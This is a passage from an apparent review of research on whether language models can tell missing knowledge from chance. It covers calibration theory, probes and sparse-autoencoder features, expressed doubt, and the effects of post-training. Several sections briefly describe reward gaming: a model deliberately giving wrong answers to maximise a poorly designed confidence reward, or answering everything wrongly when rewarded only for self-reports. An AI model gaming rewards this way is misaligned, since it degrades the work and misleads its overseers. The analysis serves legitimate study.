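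For any β between 0 and 1, a second-order calibrated model's probability is guaranteed to differ from the true one by √(V/β) or more in at most a fraction β of cases. For example, if such a model gives many coins a 50% chance of heads and a V of 0.0005, then setting β to 0.05 shows that at least 95% of the coins have a true probability of heads between 40% and 60%.

For open-ended answers, Johnson and colleagues use a ratio:

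C(y | x) = p(y | x) / p(y | x, y)

They proved that the share of a model's answers that the true source would never give is at most 1 minus the average C. For a fair coin, C is 1. For a birthday the model knows nothing about, the probability of a date is 1/365 at first and 1 after the model has seen that date, so C is 1/365 and almost every answer may be false. C stays high for an answer that is improbable only because many others are also good.

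These guarantees are averages over the kinds of input the model was trained on, and they assume the model is calibrated at predicting pairs. For yes/no questions, a separate set of paired answers can give valid error bounds even if the model is miscalibrated. But those bounds also apply only to questions from the same distribution, so they don't cover a new kind of question.

### Tests of pair prediction

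Johnson and colleagues first tried the method on CIFAR-10H, a collection of small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what fraction of people would choose each label. In a harder version, they added extra classes and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table compares each method's prediction of its own squared error with the actual squared error.

| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted (harder version) | Actual (harder version) |
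|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction, better of two network designs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Pair prediction, standard network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Disagreement among eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Treating all uncertainty as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

The eight networks did not disagree more on the harder version, although their actual error nearly tripled. Pair prediction tracked the increase without losing accuracy, but it needed a correction because the models sometimes overfitted the small dataset and produced impossible negative variances.

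In a second experiment, a small transformer with 19 million parameters learned to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with a randomly chosen true statement. Early digits came up more often in training than late ones. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, C was 0.53 for the statement that the digit is even and only 0.29 for the statement that it is six. Across the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually no higher than 1 − C. But C occasionally exceeded 1, which can't happen in a calibrated model, and in rare cases it reached 10,000 or more. This tended to happen after the model had produced a garbled answer unlike anything in its training data, so the measure of ignorance was itself unreliable on unfamiliar text.

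Johnson and colleagues also applied the method to actions. They trained a model to imitate experts who cross a frozen lake and always know which patch is unsafe. The model could see the patch only half the time. Plain imitation would lead it to cross at random when the patch was hidden. With a limit on how far C could fall below 1, the model took shortcuts when it could see the patch and went around the lake when it couldn't. It did this even though it had never seen an expert make a mistake.

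### More than two answers

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of answers. In the paper's example, a model gives an X-ray a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, or the model may be unable to tell scans that clearly call for a cast from scans that clearly don't. Opinions from two independent doctors would distinguish between these two explanations.

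A higher-order predictor outputs a distribution over probabilities, such as "half of these scans have a probability of 0% and half have a probability of 100%". It is higher-order calibrated if the true probabilities have that distribution among the cases that receive the prediction. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty due to chance, is then correct on average over those cases.

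Pairs of tosses can't always provide so much detail. Suppose half the coins in bag C land heads 25% of the time and the other half 75%. In bag D, three-quarters of the coins are fair, one-eighth always land heads and one-eighth always land tails. Both bags have the same average probability of heads (50%) and the same variance (0.0625), so pairs of tosses look the same. It takes four tosses of the same coin to distinguish the bags, because the chance of all heads is then 16.0% for bag C and 17.2% for bag D.

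With k answers per case, a predictor's error relative to full higher-order calibration shrinks as 1/√k. The data required by one correction method grow with the number of possible labels raised to the power k. For ten labels, this factor is 100 when k is 2 and 10,000 when k is 4. But two answers per case are enough for some measures of uncertainty, including Brier entropy, which for a yes/no question is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes".

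Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, calculated how many pairs are needed to check a model's second-order calibration on yes/no questions. After they added a little random noise to the model's outputs, the error of their estimate shrank roughly as 1/√n for n pairs, so halving the error takes about four times as many pairs. They proved that no method can do substantially better. Ordinary calibration has a similar rate in the same setting, so the harder part is getting second answers at all. Without the noise or some other added structure, the error may not shrink to zero in the worst case, however many pairs there are.

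Single outcomes are not enough to check a model's reported spread. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, calls a model epistemically calibrated if, for each distribution of probabilities it reports, the outcome occurs as often as the distribution's average implies. Hoarau proves that in such a model, the spread adds no information about the outcome beyond the average. This is compatible with pair prediction, since the next toss of a coin from bag B has a 50% chance of heads however much the model knows about its own ignorance. But a model that wrongly reported every coin in bag B as fair would also meet Hoarau's criterion, and only a second toss of the same coin would expose the mistake.

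### Why ordinary text is a poor source of pairs

A long passage of text usually occurs only once, and any repeat is usually a copy. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* that if y₂ is always a duplicate of y₁, a model trained on pairs can measure only its total uncertainty, not how much of it comes from chance. If each record is duplicated, a fair coin appears to give two heads half the time, just like the coins in bag B. Duplicated web pages could also make a chance outcome look like a fixed fact.

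Some fields have real pairs of results for the same case. Scientists often repeat measurements, which is why Foglia and colleagues adapted pair prediction to numerical results. Developers could also pay several experts to answer the same question, or sample repeatedly from a larger "teacher" model. A student model trained on the teacher's answers could learn to detect where it has learned less than the teacher, but it would treat variation caused by gaps in the teacher's knowledge as chance. Some outcomes, such as what happens to a particular patient, occur only once, so they can't provide a pair.

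### Comparing a small model with a large one

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. When a small model is unsure of the next token, they attribute its uncertainty to missing knowledge if the larger model is almost certain, and to chance if the larger model is also unsure.

A linear probe on LLaMA 7B's activations predicted whether LLaMA 30B would be almost certain about a token or about as unsure as the smaller model, with an AUROC of 0.94. The test used Wikipedia articles written after the models' training, and included only tokens for which LLaMA 7B's uncertainty was similar. LLaMA 7B's own entropy gave an AUROC of only 0.54. Without further training, the probe scored 0.88 on text from question-and-answer forums, 0.82 on code and 0.79 on European Parliament proceedings.

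The small model's activations therefore contain information that its spread of probabilities doesn't show. This is consistent with Tomov's proof, which covers only scores based on the probabilities. The tokens that only the larger model predicted with confidence tended to be dates, names of people and technical terms. LLaMA 7B has probably learned from other examples that such tokens have one right answer, and can detect this even when it can't predict the answer.

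The probe is far from a practical detector. Its high score came from a test that left out intermediate cases, and including them reduced the AUROC to between 0.80 and 0.83 with LLaMA 65B as the larger model. Tokens that only the larger model predicts confidently are rare in ordinary text. One version of the probe, trained to predict the larger model's entropy, detected only 14% of them in such text, and 30% of the tokens it flagged were false positives.

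The labels also have a serious flaw because they can count missing knowledge as chance. One passage breaks off in the middle of the dates of Anastas Ngjela's life. These dates are fixed facts, but LLaMA 30B's prediction of the next words was uncertain, so the method counted the uncertainty as chance. A warning should detect facts that neither model has learned.

### Showing a model its own answer

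Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues also tried a method that resembles cheating but uses a larger model only to check the results. They showed a model a passage with a possible next token, then the same passage again, and measured whether it copied the token. The model should copy the token if it lacks a fact, but not if it expects the next token to vary.

They first trained a small language model on artificial questions. Some had a fixed answer, while others had an answer drawn at random each time, and the first digit of the question showed which kind it was. Some training prompts contained an earlier copy of the question with an answer. The trained model adopted suggested answers to fixed questions, even when the suggestions were wrong, but ignored suggestions for random questions. It had learned the distinction by predicting answers in sequences that sometimes contained real question-answer pairs.

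With LLaMA 7B and real text, the method reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's entropy. With LLaMA 30B, and LLaMA 65B as the judge, it reached only 0.61. In one test, likely tokens gave 0.68 and randomly chosen tokens still gave 0.61, which means that much of the signal didn't depend on suggesting a plausible answer. Removing the marker that separates documents reduced the score to 0.56.

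The method failed on Pythia, another family of models trained to predict the next token. It scored 0.53 to 0.54 because these models tended to copy whatever they had just seen. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues suspect the cause is how Pythia's training data marked boundaries between documents.

### Whether the objective or the data sets the limit

Whether a model can learn to tell missing knowledge from chance depends mainly on the form of the data. Johnson and colleagues trained models with the log loss on both image labels and text, and the models learned to separate the two when each case had two independent answers. The same loss doesn't teach this when the second answer is a copy of the first. If the data has only one outcome for each case and the model can't tell the cases apart, no objective can teach it the difference without further assumptions about the world. The eight networks' small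 disagreement on the scrambled pictures shows that such assumptions can be wrong.

Next-token training may still have an indirect advantage, because broad text contains many examples of which kinds of question have fixed answers. A model can use these examples to recognise that a birthday it hasn't learned is a missing fact rather than a matter of chance. But this depends on the question resembling others in the training data, so it is least reliable for new kinds of question.

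## Signs of the unknown inside text-trained models, and whether they reach words

A text-trained model can learn that a birthday is a fixed fact even when it hasn't learned the date. The fourth premise of the argument for "yes" also requires the model to read its own signal of ignorance and report it. Researchers have found such signals inside language models, and at least one of them seems to come from text prediction alone. There is much less evidence that a model puts the signal into words unless somebody prompts or trains it to.

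### Features for known and unknown names

The best evidence for the internal signal comes from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, who used a tool called a sparse autoencoder. A model's activations at one layer form a long vector x, and each number in it usually plays a part in many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder approximates the vector as a sum of simpler parts:

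x ≈ b + Σ_j a_j d_j

Here b is a constant, each d_j is a fixed direction, and a_j measures how strongly that direction is present. The autoencoder has far more directions to choose from than x has numbers, but its training loss discourages it from using many at once:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero a_j)

where x̂ is the reconstructed vector and λ sets the penalty. The directions that result, usually called features, often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a sentiment.

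Ferrando and colleagues used autoencoders built for Gemma 2, a family of open Google models. They collected names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and had the models complete facts about each one. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

They then scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other. For example, a feature that is active on 90% of unknown names and 10% of known ones scores 0.8 as an unknown-name feature. To avoid features specific to one type, such as films or players, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types and chose the top one.

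In the 2-billion-parameter model, the feature that best marked known names was active on LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". The feature that best marked unknown names was active on the invented player Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Features that worked across all four types of name were concentrated in the middle layers. As a check, Ferrando and colleagues tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles, and the known-name features less often.

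These features came from the base model, which only predicts text. Ferrando and colleagues next tested whether they affect the chat version, which Google had fine-tuned to decline some questions it can't answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown names and added a multiple of one feature's direction to the activations:

x_new = x + α d

Adding the unknown-name direction made the model refuse almost every time, for all four types. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly. For example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but adding the known-name direction made it invent an answer. Adding the unknown-name direction made it refuse a question about a famous player.

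These additions were about twice as large as the activations themselves, so they might have disrupted the model in ways that ordinary inputs never do. A second intervention avoids this objection. Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's weights so that no part of it could write to the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. (Neither test shows whether a model can detect that someone has altered its activations.)

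They also found part of the mechanism. Some of the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, copy facts from the end of a name to the place where the answer will appear. These heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones, and adding the unknown-name direction made them attend less even to well-known names. The direction therefore seems to affect whether the model retrieves facts about a name, as well as whether it refuses.

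The base model had a signal for unfamiliar names before anyone trained it to decline questions, and the chat model's refusals depend on that signal. Fine-tuning probably connected the existing signal to refusal, which would be easier than building a new detector. Ferrando and colleagues found similar but weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B.

The result supports the first half of the fourth premise, but the study includes no network trained in another way, so it doesn't show that only text prediction could produce such a signal. The signal is also about names, and a model may lack the fact a user asks for even when the name appeared many times in its training text. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a version of Wikipedia in which they had labelled the mentions of people, places and other entities.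 The models answered 66% of questions correctly when the subject and the answer often appeared together in the training text, but only 7.4% of all questions.

The known-name and unknown-name features had less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, it was biased towards "yes" even for unknown names. Adding the features shifted its answers in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown names.

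In an earlier Gemma chat model, they found another feature that predicted mistakes. It was most active on news text such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation", and its activity just before an answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. Text about what other people don't know may have given the model a concept that also responds to gaps in its own knowledge. But the feature came from a chat model, so fine-tuning could also have produced it.

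### Whether a model answers or declines by default

If fine-tuning connects the signal to refusals, it can do so in different ways. In one of the two arrangements that Kazei (2026) contrasts in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, declining is the default and features for recognised names suppress it. Anthropic researchers reported this arrangement in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model in 2025, and Kazei interprets the Gemma 2 results in the same way. On this account, a model hallucinates when recognition suppresses the refusal even though the model lacks the fact. A question about an obscure paper by a famous scientist could have this effect, because the model would recognise the scientist's name but not the paper.

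Kazei found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-1.7B, a small, post-trained open model from Alibaba. The test's 784 questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and events after the training data ended. The model answered 235 correctly, answered 402 wrongly and declined 147. All 147 declined questions were about events after the cutoff. The model declined none of the obscure questions and got two-thirds of them wrong. When asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Academy Awards, for example, it confidently named the wrong actor.

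The model's refusals seem to depend on a cue that the question is about recent events, not on whether the model knows the answer. A test set with only easy old questions and recent ones would have hidden this, because the recent questions would have been almost exactly the ones the model couldn't answer.

Kazei also tried to turn wrong answers into refusals by adding a refusal direction to the activations just before the model began to write. When the added vector was slightly smaller in magnitude than the activations, 29 of 30 answers opened with the wording of a refusal, typically "As of". Only nine of the 30 ended as refusals, and in the rest the model went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its activations, had about the same effect. Subtracting the direction made the model attempt most of the questions it had declined, and nearly all its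 attempts were wrong. The direction therefore controls how the answer opens, but it doesn't supply missing knowledge or reliably stop the model from guessing.

Kazei then searched 32,768 autoencoder features for one that marks an invented answer and found none. The features most associated with wrong answers concerned topic, phrasing and format. When a fact is absent, the model may invent an answer through the same process it normally uses to answer. But the search could have missed a signal, because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the activations.

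Other small models behave differently. From the same set, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tests whether models recognise people's names, reports a similar split. Some models often replied that they didn't know a person, while others always produced a confident biography.

Kazei attributes the difference mainly to post-training. Meta's recipe for Llama 3 includes a stage that finds questions the model gets confidently wrong and trains it to decline them, and Alibaba's report on Qwen3 describes nothing equivalent. This explanation is plausible, but the models also had different pretraining data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

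Misleading correlations in the training data can also weaken refusals. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that models declined fewer questions about unknown people as these correlations grew stronger. For example, if nearly everyone with a certain surname in the training data came from one city, a model could guess that city for a stranger with the same surname, and the guess's probability alone might not distinguish it from a fact.

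### Probes for unanswerable questions

Names are only one kind of unknown. Researchers have also trained probes to detect questions that have no answer in the information given. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, gave two post-trained models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, a passage and a question about it. In half the cases the passage didn't contain the answer. They subtracted the average activations for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones:

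v = mean h(unanswerable) − mean h(answerable)

This gave one candidate direction for each layer and token position. The chosen direction was the one that, when added to the activations, most increased the probability that the model would reply "unanswerable". A new question's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

The method worked well on four sets of questions. Its F1 score, which combines how many unanswerable questions it catches with how often the questions it flags are in fact unanswerable, was between 75.9% and 96.4%. A conventional probe did slightly better when Lavi and colleagues trained and tested it on the same set. But on other sets, the probe's catch rate fell by an average of 30 percentage points, compared with 7 for the single direction. With a large enough push along that direction, the models abstained in 96% of cases.

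High scores like these can be misleading if the unanswerable questions are worded differently from the answerable ones. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in six open models, using three kinds of unanswerable question: mathematics problems with a missing quantity, questions about a passage that lacked the answer, and questions that nobody can settle, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?"

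On two popular collections of the last kind, SelfAware and KUQ, a classifier based only on which words appeared in the question, with no access to a language model's activations, reached an AUROC of 0.94. It still scored 0.89 to 0.91 when Kamiński and colleagues trained it on one collection and tested it on the other. Both collections take their answerable questions from trivia sets, but their unanswerable questions were written separately. A probe could therefore score well by distinguishing trivia from philosophy, without detecting whether a question can be answered.

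Kamiński and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing the part of the activations that word choice could predict. A probe on what remained still scored 0.81 to 0.92 on SelfAware, so the activations contained information beyond the wording. Better-designed questions avoid the problem. In one set, each question appears twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a similar passage that doesn't. The word-based classifier scored 0.48 there, no better than chance and far below the probes.

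It is unclear whether there is one general signal of unanswerability. Probes trained on one set of incomplete mathematics problems scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another, and probes trained on one set of passages scored 0.77 to 0.90 on another. But probes trained on SelfAware did little better than chance on one of the mathematics sets. In some models the gap between these results shrank after the correction for word choice, so Kamiński and colleagues don't conclude that the different kinds of unanswerable question have separate signals.

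The probes also failed in a conversational test, where a user revealed the details of a task one message at a time and the probe had to detect when the model had enough information. In three of the four models tested, probes trained on single questions scored between 0.20 and 0.55 in the layers where they normally work best. They typically signaled one or two messages too early that the information was complete. Probes trained on conversations scored about 0.93, but a classifier that used only the words of the user's messages did just as well.

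Kazei applied the same kind of check to Qwen3-1.7B. Among questions about recent events, a probe on the activations distinguished refusals from wrong answers 9.6 percentage points more accurately than the best classifier based on the question alone. The activations improved predictions of whether an answer would be right by at most 3 points, which is within the noise. Llama 3.2 3B was again different, with activations that improved predictions of correctness by about 25 points on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame. The improvement on PopQA was 4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for a larger Qwen3 model.

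These probes support the case for text prediction less than their scores suggest. All the models had been through post-training, which could have produced the signals. A question may also be unanswerable for everyone, which is different from the model lacking a fact that people know. A feature that appears in a base model and tracks what that model has learned is better evidence for the fourth premise than a higher-scoring probe on a chat model.

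### Words of doubt in models trained only on text

Chen and colleagues tested whether a model expresses its ignorance after pretraining alone. Their Classical Chinese model has 318 million parameters and was trained only to predict the next token in 1.56 billion tokens of histories, Confucian classics, Buddhist and Daoist scriptures, medical works and poems. These texts contain many ways to express doubt, so the model had the vocabulary to express ignorance.

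They first checked for an internal signal, using three groups of 92 prompts about Chinese history. The first group described real events, such as a general's march from Longxi. The second described invented events, such as an order to conquer the Arab Empire. The third added fictional details to real events. In one prompt, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination in 1057, which is true, and then presents the emperor with the art of flying, which is invented.

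The model's average perplexity was 2.39 times as high on the invented events as on the real ones, and 4.24 times as high on the mixed prompts. Chen and colleagues think a famous name leads the model to assign higher probability to certain events, so a false detail about that person raises perplexity more than a wholly invented episode does.

The complete prompts about real events appeared at most once in the training text, so the model can't simply have memorised them, but fragments of them were more common. The phrase about the march from Longxi occurs 40 times, while the one about a campaign against the Arab Empire never occurs. Some of the difference in perplexity may therefore come from familiar phrases rather than knowledge of the events. Perplexity also overlaps between the groups. If it followed a bell curve in each group, the reported averages and spreads would give an AUROC of about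 0.77 for telling invented events from real ones.

Chen and colleagues then sampled 30 to 50 continuations of each prompt at each of seven points in training and counted expressions of doubt, such as "not known", "never heard of" and "this foolish minister does not know". On average, these were less common in answers to unfamiliar questions than in answers to familiar ones. In a small set of prompts that they followed throughout training, the perplexity ratio between invented and real events rose from 1.21 to 1.50, while the rate of doubt on unfamiliar questions stayed between about 2% and 8%, with no upward trend.

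They repeated the tests on GPT-2, a family of English models from 2019, and on the Japanese rinna models. These also had no post-training.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity on invented events ÷ real events | Doubt on familiar questions | Doubt on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 318 million | 2.39 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 1.70 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
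| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 2.09 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 2.47 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 2.51 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| rinna Small | 110 million | 0.55 | 0% | 0% |
| rinna Medium | 336 million | 0.78 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| rinna 1B | 1.3 billion | 1.57 | 0.7% | 0% |

Six of the eight models assigned significantly higher surprisal to invented events than to real ones, and the ratio between the two grew with model size in both families. None expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions. GPT-2 XL came closest, expressing doubt 4.7% of the time on unfamiliar questions and 2.7% on familiar ones, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Given "The population of Mars is approximately", it continued with "6.6 billion people" and a population density.

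The amount of doubt a model expresses seems to follow the habits of its training texts. Ministers in classical Chinese texts profess ignorance as a courtesy, web pages hedge occasionally, and the encyclopedia articles in the Japanese training data hardly ever do. This is expected from next-token training, which teaches a model to copy the doubt of the writers of its training texts rather than express its own.

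Chen and colleagues conclude that saying "I don't know" doesn't emerge from language modelling and requires explicit training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. They regard the reversal in the Classical Chinese model as only suggestive, but they state the broader claim more confidently than their evidence allows.

The most obvious difficulty is that the largest model tested has 1.56 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that models with 7 billion or more might behave differently, but consider this unlikely because they saw no trend across the sizes they tried. However, their largest Japanese model showed an internal difference between real and invented history, while two smaller ones did not. The ability to express doubt could likewise appear only above a certain size.

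The measurements of expressed doubt are also rough. The English test used 30 questions and the Japanese test only 10. Counting set phrases misses doubt expressed in other words and includes polite formulas that express none. Many of the sample prompts asserted something false and left the model to continue. A page that begins by saying Benjamin Franklin invented the smartphone in 1776 is probably fiction or a joke, so it is sensible to predict more of the same. A model that continues the story may still have noticed that it is untrue.

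The corpus also matters, because a model might learn to express doubt appropriately from texts in which people reliably say "I don't know" about obscure things and answer questions about common ones. Imitating those texts would roughly work if the things obscure to the writers were also the things the model had learned least about. Classical Chinese texts are a poor source of such examples, because their expressions of ignorance often come just before a detailed answer.

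There is also evidence that larger models can report on their knowledge without any change to their parameters. When Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic put 20 examples in the prompt, their largest model gave reasonably well-calibrated probabilities that its own answers were true. The examples showed the model what was wanted, so this wasn't spontaneous doubt. The study by Chen and colleagues therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that small text-trained models can have an internal signal of unfamiliarity and still not express it unprompted.

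### Training a model to say what it knows

If the signal is already present, a little training might be enough to connect it to words. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives "61%" as an example. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) credits the GPT-3 work as the first to elicit uncertainty in words, before others did it by prompting alone.

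According to Chen and colleagues, GPT-3's stated confidence became well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning and remained moderately so on different kinds of question. Putting doubt into words therefore doesn't require reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues attributed the calibration to representations from pretraining that already tracked the model's uncertainty but didn't affect what it said.

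A more recent version starts by finding out what the model knows. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), researchers at the Korean company Naver and two universities asked the base version of Llama 3.2 3B each training question five times, with different worked examples in the prompt. The share of correct answers became the question's knowledge score, KS. They then fine-tuned the model on the right answers, giving each question the weight

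w = (5 · KS + 1) / 6

Questions that the model always got right had a weight of 1, while those it always got wrong had a weight of 1/6 and a marker meaning "I don't know" after the answer. The trained model still gives an answer, but it can add the marker as a warning. For example, when asked where the host of the quiz show *Pressure Pad* was born, it output "Glasgow, Scotland" followed by the marker.

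The method produced fewer unnecessary warnings than R-Tuning, an earlier method that divides questions into known and unknown. On HaluEval, a set of general questions, the model attached the marker to 11% of its correct answers, compared with 50% for R-Tuning. The table shows the results on three sets of new questions, with the last column calculated from the published figures.

| Questions | Answers that were wrong | Marked answers that were wrong | Right answers marked | Wrong answers marked |
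|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (HaluEval) | 70% | 92% | 11% | about 56% |
| Medical (MedQA) | 82% | 91% | 22% | about 51% |
| Science (SciQ) | 37% | 78% | 4% | about 22% |

The second column of figures is less impressive when compared with the first. The model got 82% of the medical questions wrong, so a marker placed at random would have landed on a wrong answer that often. The marker was more informative on the science questions, where a marked answer was twice as likely to be wrong as one picked at random, but it missed nearly four in five of the wrong answers.

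This kind of training could teach a model to recognise its own ignorance, or only to recognise the types of question it tends to get wrong. A student does the latter by saying "I'm bad at dates" without trying to recall the date in question. Both abilities can make stated confidence more useful, but the second won't reveal a gap in a subject where the model is usually right.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, designed tests to separate the two. They asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. The simplest measure is how often the two agree, but a model that gets 90% of questions right can reach 90% agreement by always saying "yes". Park and colleagues therefore used a measure from psychology:

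d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model outputs "yes" when its answer is right, and the false-alarm rate is how often it outputs "yes" when its answer is wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve. A model that always outputs "yes" shows no ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, however accurate it is. For example, a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31% give a d′ of 1.

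Commercial models ranked differently by agreement than by d′. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest agreement, at 91%, but it answered "yes" to 96% of questions and its d′ was only 0.68. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had lower agreement but higher d′, at 0.94 and 0.95.

Park and colleagues then trained small open models that had already been post-trained. They made many copies of a model, each with slightly different random changes to its parameters, scored each copy, and moved the model towards the changes that scored best. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and another for correctly stating whether it knew the answer. The point for a correct answer matters because a model rewarded only for its statements could get full marks by answering everything wrongly and saying that it knew nothing.

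Qwen2.5 3B's d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02, higher than that of the much larger commercial models. The improvement carried over when the model was instructed to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, an instruction never used in training. Its choice to answer or abstain then matched what it could answer correctly 78% of the time, up from 60%.

Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 1.5B on fictional events, which could not have been in its pretraining data. They taught it half of a collection of questions and answers about these events, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The model then answered about half the questions correctly, but its reports barely distinguished the ones it knew from the ones it didn't (d′ = 0.20). They next trained it to report its knowledge, using real trivia and no questions about whether it knew the fictional facts. Its d′ on the fictional events rose to 0.65, but its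 reports matched whether it answered correctly only 49% of the time, down from 54%.

A rule about which real-world subjects are difficult wouldn't have helped much with invented events, so the higher d′ suggests that the model had learned something more general about checking whether it could produce an answer. But the fall in agreement makes this weak evidence, and differences in how easy the fictional answers were to guess may explain part of the gain. Applying only the largest 10% of the parameter changes raised d′ for the model's reports on real trivia from 0.20 to 0.75, compared with 0.93 for all of them. This fits the idea that the training mainly connects existing knowledge to a report.

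## How preference training and reinforcement learning change a model's uncertainty

Post-training can connect a model's internal signals to its words, but it can also distort those signals. Most people use models that have been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, and often all three, so the good calibration of base models helps them only if it survives post-training. Post-training usually makes a model's probabilities overconfident, though the size of the effect varies widely with the training objective and data.

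### What each objective rewards

In the earlier example where "yes" is right 60% of the time, the log loss favours giving "yes" a probability of 60%, and a right-or-wrong reward favours 100%. The training steps show how the two objectives pull on the same model. The model computes a raw score z and turns it into a probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). On average, a step on the log loss changes z in proportion to

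0.6 − q

and a step on the reward changes it in proportion to

(0.6 − 0.4) · q(1 − q)

At q = 0.6 the first expression is zero, so the log loss leaves q unchanged, but the second is 0.048, so the reward raises q. At q = 0.9 the first expression is −0.3, so the log loss lowers q, while the reward still raises it. The reward never lowers q, so q drifts towards 1 unless something else prevents this, such as a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

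A reward can favour honesty if the model states its confidence separately. Damani and colleagues introduced this idea in 2025 as reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, describe the reward as one point for a right answer, minus a squared penalty on the stated confidence c:

R = 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right

R = −c² if the answer is wrong

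If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero only when c = p. If "yes" has a 60% chance of being correct, a model that answers "yes" earns 0.36 on average when it states 60% and 0.20 when it states 100%. The p² term rewards choosing the more likely answer, since answering "no" and stating 40% earns only 0.16.

Damani and colleagues' guarantee of both accuracy and calibration holds only for some penalties. With a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one, the model could get a higher reward by giving a wrong answer on purpose. Answering "yes" with a calibrated confidence of 60% would give an average reward of about −0.07, while an absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0% would give zero.

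Under RLCR, a model's stated confidence in an answer can differ from the probability that it gives that answer. If "yes" is 60% likely to be correct, the model earns the most reward by always answering "yes" and stating 60% confidence. Fifty sampled answers would all be "yes", so only the stated confidence would show the uncertainty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does use a log loss, but it scores predictions of which answer people prefer. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the reward implied by a DPO-trained model as

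r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π is the model, π_ref is the model before DPO, and β is a constant. Training fits the difference between two answers' rewards to the log odds that people prefer one to the other. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. The loss is lowest when the odds of the model writing A and not B have grown by a factor of (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). With β = 0.1, a common setting, that factor is about 58. If the two answers started out equally likely, A ends up with 98% of their combined probability. A loss can therefore be proper for preferences and still leave the model's answer probabilities far too extreme.

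In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call it "preference collapse" when a model favours one answer more strongly than people do. They argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct.

### How much calibration post-training costs

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, then gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets half right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the ECE is 12 points.

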